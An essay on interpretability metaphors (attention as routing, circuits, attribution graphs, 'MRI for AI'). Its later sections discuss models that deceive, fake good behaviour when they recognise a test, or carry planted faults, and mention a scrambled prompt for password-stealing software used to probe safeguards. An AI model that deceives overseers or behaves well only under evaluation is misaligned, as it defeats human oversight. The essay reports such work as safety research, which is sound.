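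In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that an attention head does two separate jobs. Its query and key matrices determine where it reads, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. You can see this separation by running a model once, recording all the attention weights, and running it again with those weights held fixed. In a model made only of attention layers, the second run involves only multiplying and adding.

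A high weight therefore doesn't guarantee a large contribution. Suppose a head compares two tokens and gets scores of 2 and 0 after the division:

| | Score | Weight | Value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 2 | 0.88 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Second token | 0 | 0.12 | (5, 0) | (0.60, 0) |

The first token gets 88% of the attention and adds nothing to the output, but it scales down the second token's contribution. Without the first token, the second would get all the weight and the output would be (5, 0).

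Such tokens are useful in real models. A head's weights must sum to one, so even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere, and putting it on a token with a small value vector does little harm. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues used the name "attention sinks" for the tokens at the start of a text, which receive a large share of many heads' attention regardless of their content. When software dropped those tokens to save memory, the models' predictions became much worse, and keeping just the first four was enough to fix them. A large attention weight therefore doesn't show that a token's content is important to the model.

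Because where an attention head reads is separate from what it copies, it should also make a particular kind of mistake. Elhage and colleagues studied models with a single attention layer, where a head might learn to look back from "in" to an earlier "keep" and predict "mind", as in "keep it in mind". If the same head also learns "keep them at bay", it must raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" as well, because what it copies from "keep" is the same whether the current word is "in" or "at". They often found such errors in the models' weights, though the idea of human focus gives no reason to look for them.

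### Attention weights as explanations

Before transformers became standard, many language programs used a recurrent network with one attention layer on top. The recurrent network produced a list of numbers for each word, and the attention layer took a weighted average of those lists, which the program used to make a decision, such as whether a film review was positive. Researchers coloured the words by weight and presented the heat map as the reason for the decision. Some did this for medical predictions. In 2016, Li and colleagues wrote that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models".

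Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this belief, which one of them had earlier promoted. They used "explanation" to mean a faithful one, in which the highlighted words are responsible for the prediction. They trained recurrent networks to classify reviews, tweets, news and hospital records, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

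Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with a standard measure of how sensitive the prediction is to each word. On a scale where 1 means that both rank the words in the same order and 0 means no relation, the average was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for classifying posts as about hockey or baseball. They then shuffled the weights among the words and found that the prediction often barely changed. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction almost the same. In one negative review, the original heat map highlighted "waste", from "what a waste of time". When they put the weight on "was" instead, the network still gave the review a score of 0.01, meaning negative.

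The results had exceptions. When a hospital record showed that a patient had diabetes, moving the attention did change the prediction, probably because only a few words indicated the diagnosis. For film reviews, the agreement between attention and word sensitivity rose to about 0.65 when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately. This suggests that much of the earlier disagreement arose because the recurrent network had already mixed the words together, so the weight labelled "waste" applied to a list of numbers that could contain information from the whole review.

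*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) asked only whether attention weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, ignoring how those inputs relate to the original words. Serrano and Smith set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the network's decision changed. In networks that attended to whole sentences, setting the highest weight to zero left the decision unchanged for at least 84% of documents in every dataset.

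That result alone is weak evidence against attention, because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to identify the topic. Serrano and Smith also removed inputs in order of attention weight until the decision changed, and compared this with removing them in order of sensitivity. If attention ranked importance well, it should have needed about as few removals as sensitivity. In every network that mixed neighbouring words before the attention layer, the sensitivity ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. Without such mixing, attention did about as well or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

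Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted that attention weights matched word sensitivity poorly but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights by hand, separately for each text, whereas a real network computes its weights using parts trained along with the rest of it. An average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens, so it is unsurprising that many different weighted averages of them produce the same single score. Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as giving *an* explanation rather than the only one, and the existence of another does not make it false.

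"Attention is not not Explanation" showed that some tests of whether attention explains a model's predictions were uninformative, because they used tasks that barely need attention. For sorting news stories, a network forced to weight every word equally scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention.

To make a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. The networks succeeded, although their attention weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes words one at a time, to see whether the weights highlighted useful words.

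| Weights given to the simpler network | Film reviews | Film sentences | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the original network | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the network trained to attend elsewhere | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights helped most on three of the four tasks and practically tied for first on the fourth, so they contain information about which words matter. But a word can be useful for a task in general without being the reason for a particular decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish faithful explanations, which describe what the network did, from plausible ones, which make sense to a person but may not describe what it did. They think attention can still supply plausible explanations, but agree that anyone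 who wants the one true account of a decision should be wary of using attention to find it.

A doctor who sees a heat map over a hospital record is likely to take the highlighted words as a faithful explanation of the system's answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter cite research in which explanations produced after the fact increased users' trust in a system. A heat map can therefore mislead the doctor into trusting the system if the highlighted words look sensible but don't reflect how it reached its answer.

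In later work, the answer depended more on the task and the network. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the search for alternative weights failed on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes research in which the weights were essential to explaining decisions about pairs of texts and closely matched the words people picked out. That match makes an explanation plausible but not necessarily faithful. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) reports that shuffling the weights mattered much more after the recurrent network was changed to make its lists for different words less alike.

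### What transformer heads copy

The 2019 experiments provide little evidence about routing, because they used a single attention layer that fed directly into a decision, so there was nowhere else for information to go. In a transformer, one head's output can become another head's input, and the best evidence for the routing metaphor comes from following information through such a chain.

Elhage and colleagues first examined copying in a one-layer model. For each attention head, they multiplied the matrices together to get a table of how attending to any token changes the score of every possible next token. A head that copies should raise the score of the token it attends to. By their mathematical measure, which they admit is imperfect, 10 of the 12 heads were mostly copying.

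In models with two or more attention layers, a head can use information that a head in an earlier layer has moved. Suppose the text is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". At "Sally", a head in an early layer adds the information that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer uses that information to attend to "Sally" and copies it into the prediction. Elhage and colleagues called the later head an induction head. It can continue a pattern that never occurred in training, because it needs only a repetition in the text. One layer isn't enough, because the key at "Sally" would have no information about the token before it.

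Interventions show that heads do pass information along in this way. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) trained a small two-layer transformer to count how often a given letter appears in a string. A head in the first layer gathers the count at the letter in question, and a head in the second layer moves it to the colon, where the model outputs its answer. They replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from a string that had one letter changed. Replacing either head's output was enough to switch the answer. Once the first had been replaced, replacing the second made almost no further difference, as we would expect if the second head only passes on what it receives from the first.

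Huang and colleagues find out what an activation contains by training another model to generate inputs that produce nearly the same activation, then looking at what those inputs have in common. The inputs generated for the activation at the colon shared a count but had different letters, so the attention head had passed on the count and largely dropped the letter it belonged to.

### Why a head reads where it does

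Saying that a model answered "Sally" because a head attended to "Sally" explains very little. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of their own earlier work at Anthropic, which traced what heads copied but took the attention weights as given. They write that for many prompts, where the heads attend is the crux of the computation.

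Their method uses the fact that an attention score is a product of two residual streams. They first use a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each stream as a sum of features. The score then becomes a sum over pairs:

score ≈ Σ_*a* Σ_*b* *f*_*a* *g*_*b* · (*u*_*a* *W*_Q) · (*u*_*b* *W*_K)

Here *f*_*a* is the strength of feature *a* at the head's current position, *g*_*b* is the strength of feature *b* at the position the head might read, and *u*_*a* and *u*_*b* are the features' directions. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention to that position.

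Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence about Aunt Sally correctly. The largest terms in the attention scores show that the important heads respond to names of any kind and, separately, to names of aunts and uncles, not just to a repeated word. Kamath and colleagues then removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the first "Sally", but only where those heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts instead. The edit did not change the value vectors, so "Sally" was still available to copy, but the heads no longer located it.

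They had to edit between roughly 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, others in later layers start attending to it. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to edit fewer than half as many. A head may therefore have been carrying information even if switching it off alone changes nothing.

In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model's attention heads attended to the option "1945" because an earlier computation had marked it with a "correct answer" feature. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this by weakening the feature on that option and adding it to the wrong ones. Most of the computation needed to pick the answer happened before these heads acted. A heat map of this prompt would show only their attention to the right answer, so a reader might think that the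 attention had found it.

The method explains attention scores better than attention weights. Softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a token can get a high weight because the other tokens scored low, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. The features also depend on the autoencoder and inherit its problems. The analysis of "Aunt Sally" leaves out the effect of word order. If a text mentioned several aunts, the head would presumably need to attend to the most recent one.

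### Packages with mixed contents

The word "routing" suggests that information has an identifiable source. In a transformer's later layers, the residual stream at a word's position contains information that earlier heads brought from other words, so a head that reads from "Sally" may be collecting information about "Aunt". In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured how quickly this mixing makes attention maps unreliable. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They blanked out each word in turn to see how much it affected the prediction, and compared the results with the attention weights at each layer.

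| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Weights traced back to the input | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The raw weights agreed well with the words' importance in the first layer and hardly at all in the next three. The second row shows a correction that Abnar and Zuidema call attention rollout. It assumes that half of each position's content comes from attention and half stays where it was, and multiplies these shares across layers. Suppose word B reads only from word A in the first layer, and word C reads only from B in the second. The second layer's attention map shows no link between C and A, but rollout attributes a quarter of C's final content to A.

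Rollout takes the routing metaphor almost literally, treating information as a fluid divided among pipes. It ignores the value vectors, so, like a heat map, it would overstate the importance of the token that gets 88% of the attention but contributes nothing. In a transformer that classified film reviews, the scores from rollout and a similar method had correlations of at most 0.14 with how sensitive the model's output was to each word.

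A head can also pass on information about a token it barely attends to. Huang and colleagues trained another small transformer to add three-digit numbers. In one sum, a first-layer head gave nearly all its attention to one tens digit, an 8, but its output also carried information about the other tens digit. On the routing picture, the output should have contained only the 8. The inputs that produced a similar output all had another tens digit between 4 and 8, which is enough to carry a one into the hundreds. When the researchers wrote sums with a digit outside this range, both the head's attention pattern and its output changed.

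By not attending to the second digit, the head passed on information about it. If someone always hands over the larger of two cards and gives you an 8, you know the other card isn't a 9 without seeing it. Similarly, attention weights depend on every token the head could attend to, so the output can carry information that never passed through a value vector. This head was in the first layer, so no earlier head could have mixed the tokens.

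### Heads that calculate

Some attention heads change the information they carry. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit", Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads turns features for "small" into features for "large". Suppressing the "opposite" feature where those heads form their queries made the model offer synonyms such as "faible" instead. The equations permit this because *W*_V and *W*_O can transform a vector in any way that matrix multiplication allows, including copying it.

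Several attention heads together can compute new information. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to work out how many characters the line already has, how long the text's lines usually are, and whether the next word will fit. Early attention heads help add up token lengths into a running character count, which the model represents along a curve. Other heads rotate this curve against a similar one for the line's width, so that the two match when the end of the line is near. No earlier token holds the remaining space, so the heads compute it, partly through where they attend.

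The heads do take information from earlier positions, so calling this routing is partly accurate. But the metaphor implies that attention moves information and the MLP layers do the calculating, and a researcher who accepted that division would mistakenly look for the character count in the MLP layers.

The routing metaphor has spread beyond interpretability. In *Where is the Mind?*, a paper on which part of an AI system, if any, could count as a mind, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe "attention streams" that run from each position in a conversation to later ones. They are answering the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that little except the transcript connects the steps by which a model produces successive tokens, so the steps have too little in common to belong to one lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that in Llama 3 70B, a prediction after 100 tokens draws on 64,000 streams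 (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers.

That figure counts the available routes but gives little indication of how much information travels along them. Each head's attention weights sum to one, so they average 0.01 across 100 positions, and much of the total may go to an attention sink. The model could also recompute every stored key and value from the transcript, so the transcript and the model's parameters determine everything the streams hold. Beckmann and Butlin can reply that people's memories also have causes, and that what matters is whether earlier internal states shape later ones. In a transformer they do, as the experiments on induction heads show for particular cases. The routing metaphor can't settle whether this influence amounts to the kind of connection that holds a mind together.

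## Can a model be read like a circuit diagram or a brain scan?

In interpretability research, a circuit is a subset of a network's components that carries out a particular task. An induction head and the earlier head whose output it uses form a small circuit. The word brings to mind an engineer's diagram. People also call models black boxes, meaning that an observer can see the inputs and outputs but not why a given input leads to a given output. They compare the tools for looking inside to a microscope or an MRI scanner.

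These metaphors suggest different jobs for a regulator. If a model is a black box, a regulator can only test it from the outside or keep it away from decisions that someone has to explain, such as whether to grant a mortgage. If it is a circuit, or a program that researchers could decompile (translate from machine code into readable code), an inspector could check its reasoning step by step. A scan would give a diagnosis without anyone having to understand the whole model.

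"Black box" is a fair description of a model for someone who uses it through a website, but a poor one for the developer, who can read and change every weight and activation without knowing what most of them mean. If a law forced a company to hand over its weights, outsiders could see the numbers, but they wouldn't know what most of them mean either.

### A circuit for finding the right name

A transformer is easy to draw as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads, and a line joins two of them if one can read what the other wrote to the residual stream. This is a literal description of the model, but it connects almost every component to every later one, because each can read what all the earlier ones wrote. Researchers who speak of circuits also claim that a small part of the graph does a given job, in steps a person can follow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points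 out that researchers have described mechanisms in other ways. In the 1990s, for example, Giles, Omlin and colleagues treated recurrent networks as machines that move between a limited set of states as they read a sentence.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. They gave it unfinished sentences in which one person gives another something. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the next word should be "Mary". The model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and its score for the right name was 3.56 higher on average. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between probabilities, so a gap of that size makes "Mary" about *e*^3.56 ≈ 35 times as likely as "John".

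To switch off a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information about which name appeared but not that there was a name. Setting the output to zero would be cruder, because later components may depend on the head's usual output.

They also needed to know which heads affected which. They patched in a head's output from a sentence with different names, but let only one chosen part of the model receive it. If the gap between the two names' scores shrank, that connection mattered. Working backwards from the answer, they found three main groups of heads:

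- **Name mover heads** attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy it into the prediction.
- **S-inhibition heads** stop the name movers from attending to "John", the subject.
- **Duplicate token heads** detect that "John" has already appeared.

The model in effect lists the names, drops the repeated one and outputs the remaining one. To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

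The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1% of the total because they count each head separately at each position in the sentence. They left the MLP layers running throughout. Switching off all the MLP layers after the first made the model unable to do the task, so the diagram leaves out parts that the model needs.

With the other heads switched off, the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's score gap. It also helped Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. A model that finds the answer by dropping the repeated name should struggle when both names are repeated. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit,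 but the result supports their account of how the model chooses. Researchers were still using the task in 2026, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, partly because its answers are easy to check.

### Parts that replace each other

When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name mover heads at once, the score gap fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, had started copying the name instead. Wang and colleagues suspected that this came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation in language models trained without dropout. Removing one attention layer led another to make up for part of the loss.

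Backups make it hard to know when a diagram is finished. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, in which they switched off the same set of heads *K* in the circuit *C* and in the whole model *M*, and compared the results:

incompleteness = | *F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*) |

Here *F* is the average score gap between the right and wrong names. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, removing the same set of heads, *K*, should affect the circuit and the full model equally. The difference was small when the researchers chose *K* at random or removed one type of head at a time. A search for the worst case found sets of heads with a difference as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original score gap.

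It is much easier for a circuit to match the model's output than to be complete. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the full model's score gap, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. But removing the same randomly chosen heads from the smaller circuit and the full model was enough to show that the circuit was incomplete. If a company gave a regulator only the output match, the less complete circuit could look better.

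### Attribution graphs

Tracing heads by hand is slow, and one head may do unrelated jobs in different sentences. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method that draws a separate diagram, called an attribution graph, for each prompt. The graph's nodes are features rather than heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

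An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model. To build the substitute, researchers train a transcoder that imitates all the MLP layers together. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. For each prompt, they then copy the real model's attention weights and hold them fixed. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP layer's, they add an "error node" to make up the difference.

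With the attention weights fixed, the influence of feature *s* on feature *t* is a simple product:

influence = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* on this prompt and *w*ₛₜ is the combined strength of all the direct connections from *s* to *t*. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes the less important ones. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained.

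The substitute always gives the same output as the real model on that prompt, but only because the error nodes correct it. Ameisen and colleagues tested a transcoder without this correction on a smaller, 18-layer model. They excluded prompts on which the model was wrong or very confident, and the transcoder picked the same next token as the model on 50% of the remaining prompts.

Lindsey and colleagues used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also includes a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, they suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated those for California. The model answered "Sacramento". A model that had merely memorised a sentence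 about Dallas would be unlikely to change its answer, so the experiment is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own rough judgement, since there is no standard measure of insight. The examples they published are the ones that worked, and even in those, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model did.

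The method may also fail on the prompts that matter most to a regulator. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for password-stealing software in a prompt written in scrambled letters. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes for the scrambled text were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. People trying to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts like this, and a transcoder trained on ordinary text imitates the model badly on them.

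Lindsey and colleagues compare their tools to the microscope, which allowed biologists to see cells for the first time. The comparison is apt because the tools, like a microscope, show a small area in detail and miss the rest. But unlike cells, which have boundaries whether or not anyone looks at them, the features in a transcoder depend on how researchers train it. Lindsey and colleagues warn against taking the analogy too literally, because their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

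Unlike a microscope, which shows the specimen itself, an attribution graph shows a substitute for the model that may work differently inside. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by making the same change in the substitute and the real model. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew over subsequent layers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets outsiders draw and check graphs for models with public weights.

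### Many circuits for one behaviour

A radio has one wiring diagram. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network's computation also has only one. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit within it, and they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 536 possible interpretations of the logical steps its neurons carry out.

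Two explanations of a computation can give the same output for every input but describe different steps. For example, one way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and output 1 if either check passes.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. It fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to do several tasks at once, although the benefit levelled off after four tasks. This could help with language models, which do many tasks. However, when they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to language models, which none of these networks resembles. But they think anyone who expects it to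 disappear in larger models should show why.

More demanding tests can rule out some of the rival circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two components, A and B, that both copy an input of 0 or 1. The system outputs 1 if either component is 1. Either component can be switched off without changing the output, so A alone and B alone both look like the complete circuit. But forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the system output 1, whereas a circuit consisting only of B would output 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit consisting only of A in the same way, so only the circuit with both components matches the system in both tests. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival circuits.

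Defenders of circuits can reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues mention that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different things but make identical predictions. On this view, a circuit is good enough if it predicts what the model will do and helps people control it. That may satisfy an engineer, but it is less helpful to a regulator who wants to know why a bank's model turned down a loan. If one circuit relies on the applicant's income and another, equally accurate, relies on their postcode, the regulator needs to know which one the model used.

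### The salmon in the scanner

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed related to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for chance. If someone tests 1,000 spots that have no real response and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive on each, about 50 will look significant.

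Interpretability methods can go wrong in a similar way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which heat maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In its own experiments, the paper compares probes trained on real models with probes trained on 100 versions with randomised weights. In BERT, a probe for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but was not significantly better than the probes on the random versions at any layer. A probe for parts of speech beat its random counterparts only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160m, however, a probe for the latitude and longitude of places was clearly better than its random counterparts by the final layers.

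Probes can succeed on random networks because words like "terrible" already reveal a lot about a review, and passing them through random layers does not destroy that information. A probe that only beats guessing therefore doesn't show that BERT has learned anything about sentiment, though it may have. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Morcos, 2020) had already warned that relying on intuition could produce an illusion of progress in the field.

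Some researchers think these are faults of particular methods, which better methods will fix. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many of the fixes so far have been statistical controls, which everyone should use routinely. These controls also take little compute, since twenty randomised networks are enough to test a result at the usual 5% level. Researchers who study models have an advantage here over neuroscientists, who can't rewire a brain at random to see whether their method still finds something.

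### What an MRI for AI would have to do

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "brain scan" for AI models as a goal for the whole field. The scan he hoped for in *The Urgency of Interpretability* would probably find a wide range of problems in a new model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use MRI, scanning before and after treatment. Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he bet that a full "MRI for AI" would arrive within five to ten years.

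Amodei's main reason is that a deceptive model might pass any test of its behaviour. He compares testing for deception from the outside to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. As evidence that looking inside can help, he describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. But those teams knew the model had a fault. A scan of a new model would also have to be reliable when it finds no problems, which is harder to test because nobody has models known to be free of hidden problems.

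Amodei suggested that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He did not ask governments to make scans compulsory, because it was not clear what such a law should require. He also argued for export controls on chips, to give researchers another year or two to develop interpretability before the most powerful AI arrives.

Governments have mostly treated interpretability as something to fund. The US government's *AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, calls on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to start a programme with two other federal bodies on interpretability, control and robustness. Commentary on the plan used familiar metaphors. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, from the policy group ARI, covers the programme under the heading "Looking Under the Hood of AI". *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from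 the think tank AEI, argues that the plan leaves gaps and quotes an Anthropic blog post that calls models a black box.

The EU AI Act requires transparency, but it doesn't require companies to trace a model's circuits. High-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, must be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it properly. People affected by certain decisions can also ask for an explanation of the system's role. A company could probably meet these duties with good documentation.

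The 2026 International AI Safety Report says, without using a metaphor, that how and why models behave in certain ways is "often difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*). It adds that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict risk. That is a reason to look for other evidence, but seeing inside a model would help with this problem only if it made the model's behaviour easier to predict.

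### Two replies to Amodei

Amodei's essay drew two prominent replies in May 2025. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that a model is a complex system, like the weather, rather than a mechanism that researchers can take apart. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule. Because an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. A short explanation would also leave out the unusual cases, where the danger often lies.

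The argument from size counts against explaining a whole model, but not against explaining a single behaviour. Wang and colleagues tried to do only the latter. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained the model's performance less well.

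Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using it still look inside the model, but they find and change patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing each step. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that a real MRI scan shows blood flow in regions of the brain and can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron. Amodei's MRI metaphor therefore suits their approach better than tracing circuits.

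Nanda (2025) is less dismissive in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now doubts that any current line of research will provide them for AI systems far smarter than people. He thinks people who make the usual argument for interpretability apply a double standard, because they stress that a model can fake its behaviour but overlook the errors in the tools for reading its internals. Even with a tool that found real signs of deception, researchers could not easily prove that a model was free of it, because they wouldn't know what they had missed.

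One commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything that might be hidden in the rest. Another commenter replied that, as far as they knew, every existing explanation covered only a tiny part of a model and accounted for no more than 20–50% of that part.

Nanda wants to keep interpretability as one of several imperfect defences. Others include reading a model's written reasoning and questioning many copies of it to look for inconsistencies. Combining methods helps only if they fail in different ways, and evidence from inside a model might reveal some problems that behavioural tests miss. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

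By December 2025, Nanda's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) drew on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, the model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every ordinary safety check. Researchers can look for this by steering the model's activations so that it no longer treats the situation as a test, then seeing whether it behaves worse. Simple steering, which does not require a circuit diagram, was more effective than complex methods in Anthropic's work.

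## Did the metaphors decide what researchers looked for?

After 2022, many interpretability researchers shifted from studying neurons to studying directions and learned features. Some have since gone back to neurons. Each change came with a new metaphor for the network, but the metaphor may not have caused the change. A researcher can choose a tool because it is available and then describe it with whatever metaphor is popular.

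A metaphor steered research only if it came before the method, researchers had other options, and they would have chosen differently without it. The last condition is the hardest to check because nobody can rerun the history of a field. The next best evidence is a researcher's statement that the metaphor was the reason for a choice, or a comparison with another group that had the same tools but a different metaphor and did different work.

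The same history could have other explanations. Tools that are easy to run tend to spread whatever people call them, and researchers repeat what seems to have worked early on, even if the success wasn't genuine. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which popular methods gave plausible explanations of untrained networks. Such results are weak evidence for the metaphor behind a method, but they could still explain why researchers adopted the method.

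Prestige may also have influenced what researchers looked for. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the company's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. One commenter, a long-standing sceptic, noted that reverse-engineering had dominated for years and urged the community to reflect on its "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field. This is one person's opinion, and it is hard to test because a few laboratories produced the pictures, the tools and many of the results.

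The metaphor may also be roughly true. If models represent many features as directions, researchers would have found it useful to look for directions whatever they called them.

### Counting a phrase

Lee and colleagues used Google Scholar to count papers containing the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". They found two new papers in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Only three earlier papers had used the phrase or a similar one, and they were about other subjects, such as whether people picture numbers along a line. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to the 2022 paper on toy models of superposition.

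The counts measure how fast the wording spread, but not how many people changed their research because of it. They also don't show what share of interpretability papers used the phrase, which matters because interest in language models was growing quickly in the same years. A paper attacking the hypothesis counts the same as one relying on it. The counts also miss people who had the idea but used other words, including those who did arithmetic with word vectors in 2013.

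How the papers used the hypothesis is more informative. Lee and colleagues list nearly 40 that assume it to justify a linear method, such as a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a steering vector. They list 11 that report supporting examples and six that report counterexamples, with some papers in more than one group. The listed papers are a small part of the 612 they counted, so the proportions may not hold for the rest.

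Lee and colleagues warn that this practice can make a method look theoretically justified when the supporting evidence came from a different layer or a different kind of feature. Researchers who assume that a feature is linear also have little reason to try non-linear methods, so they can't know whether those would have worked better. Their results are still valid as observations about particular models.

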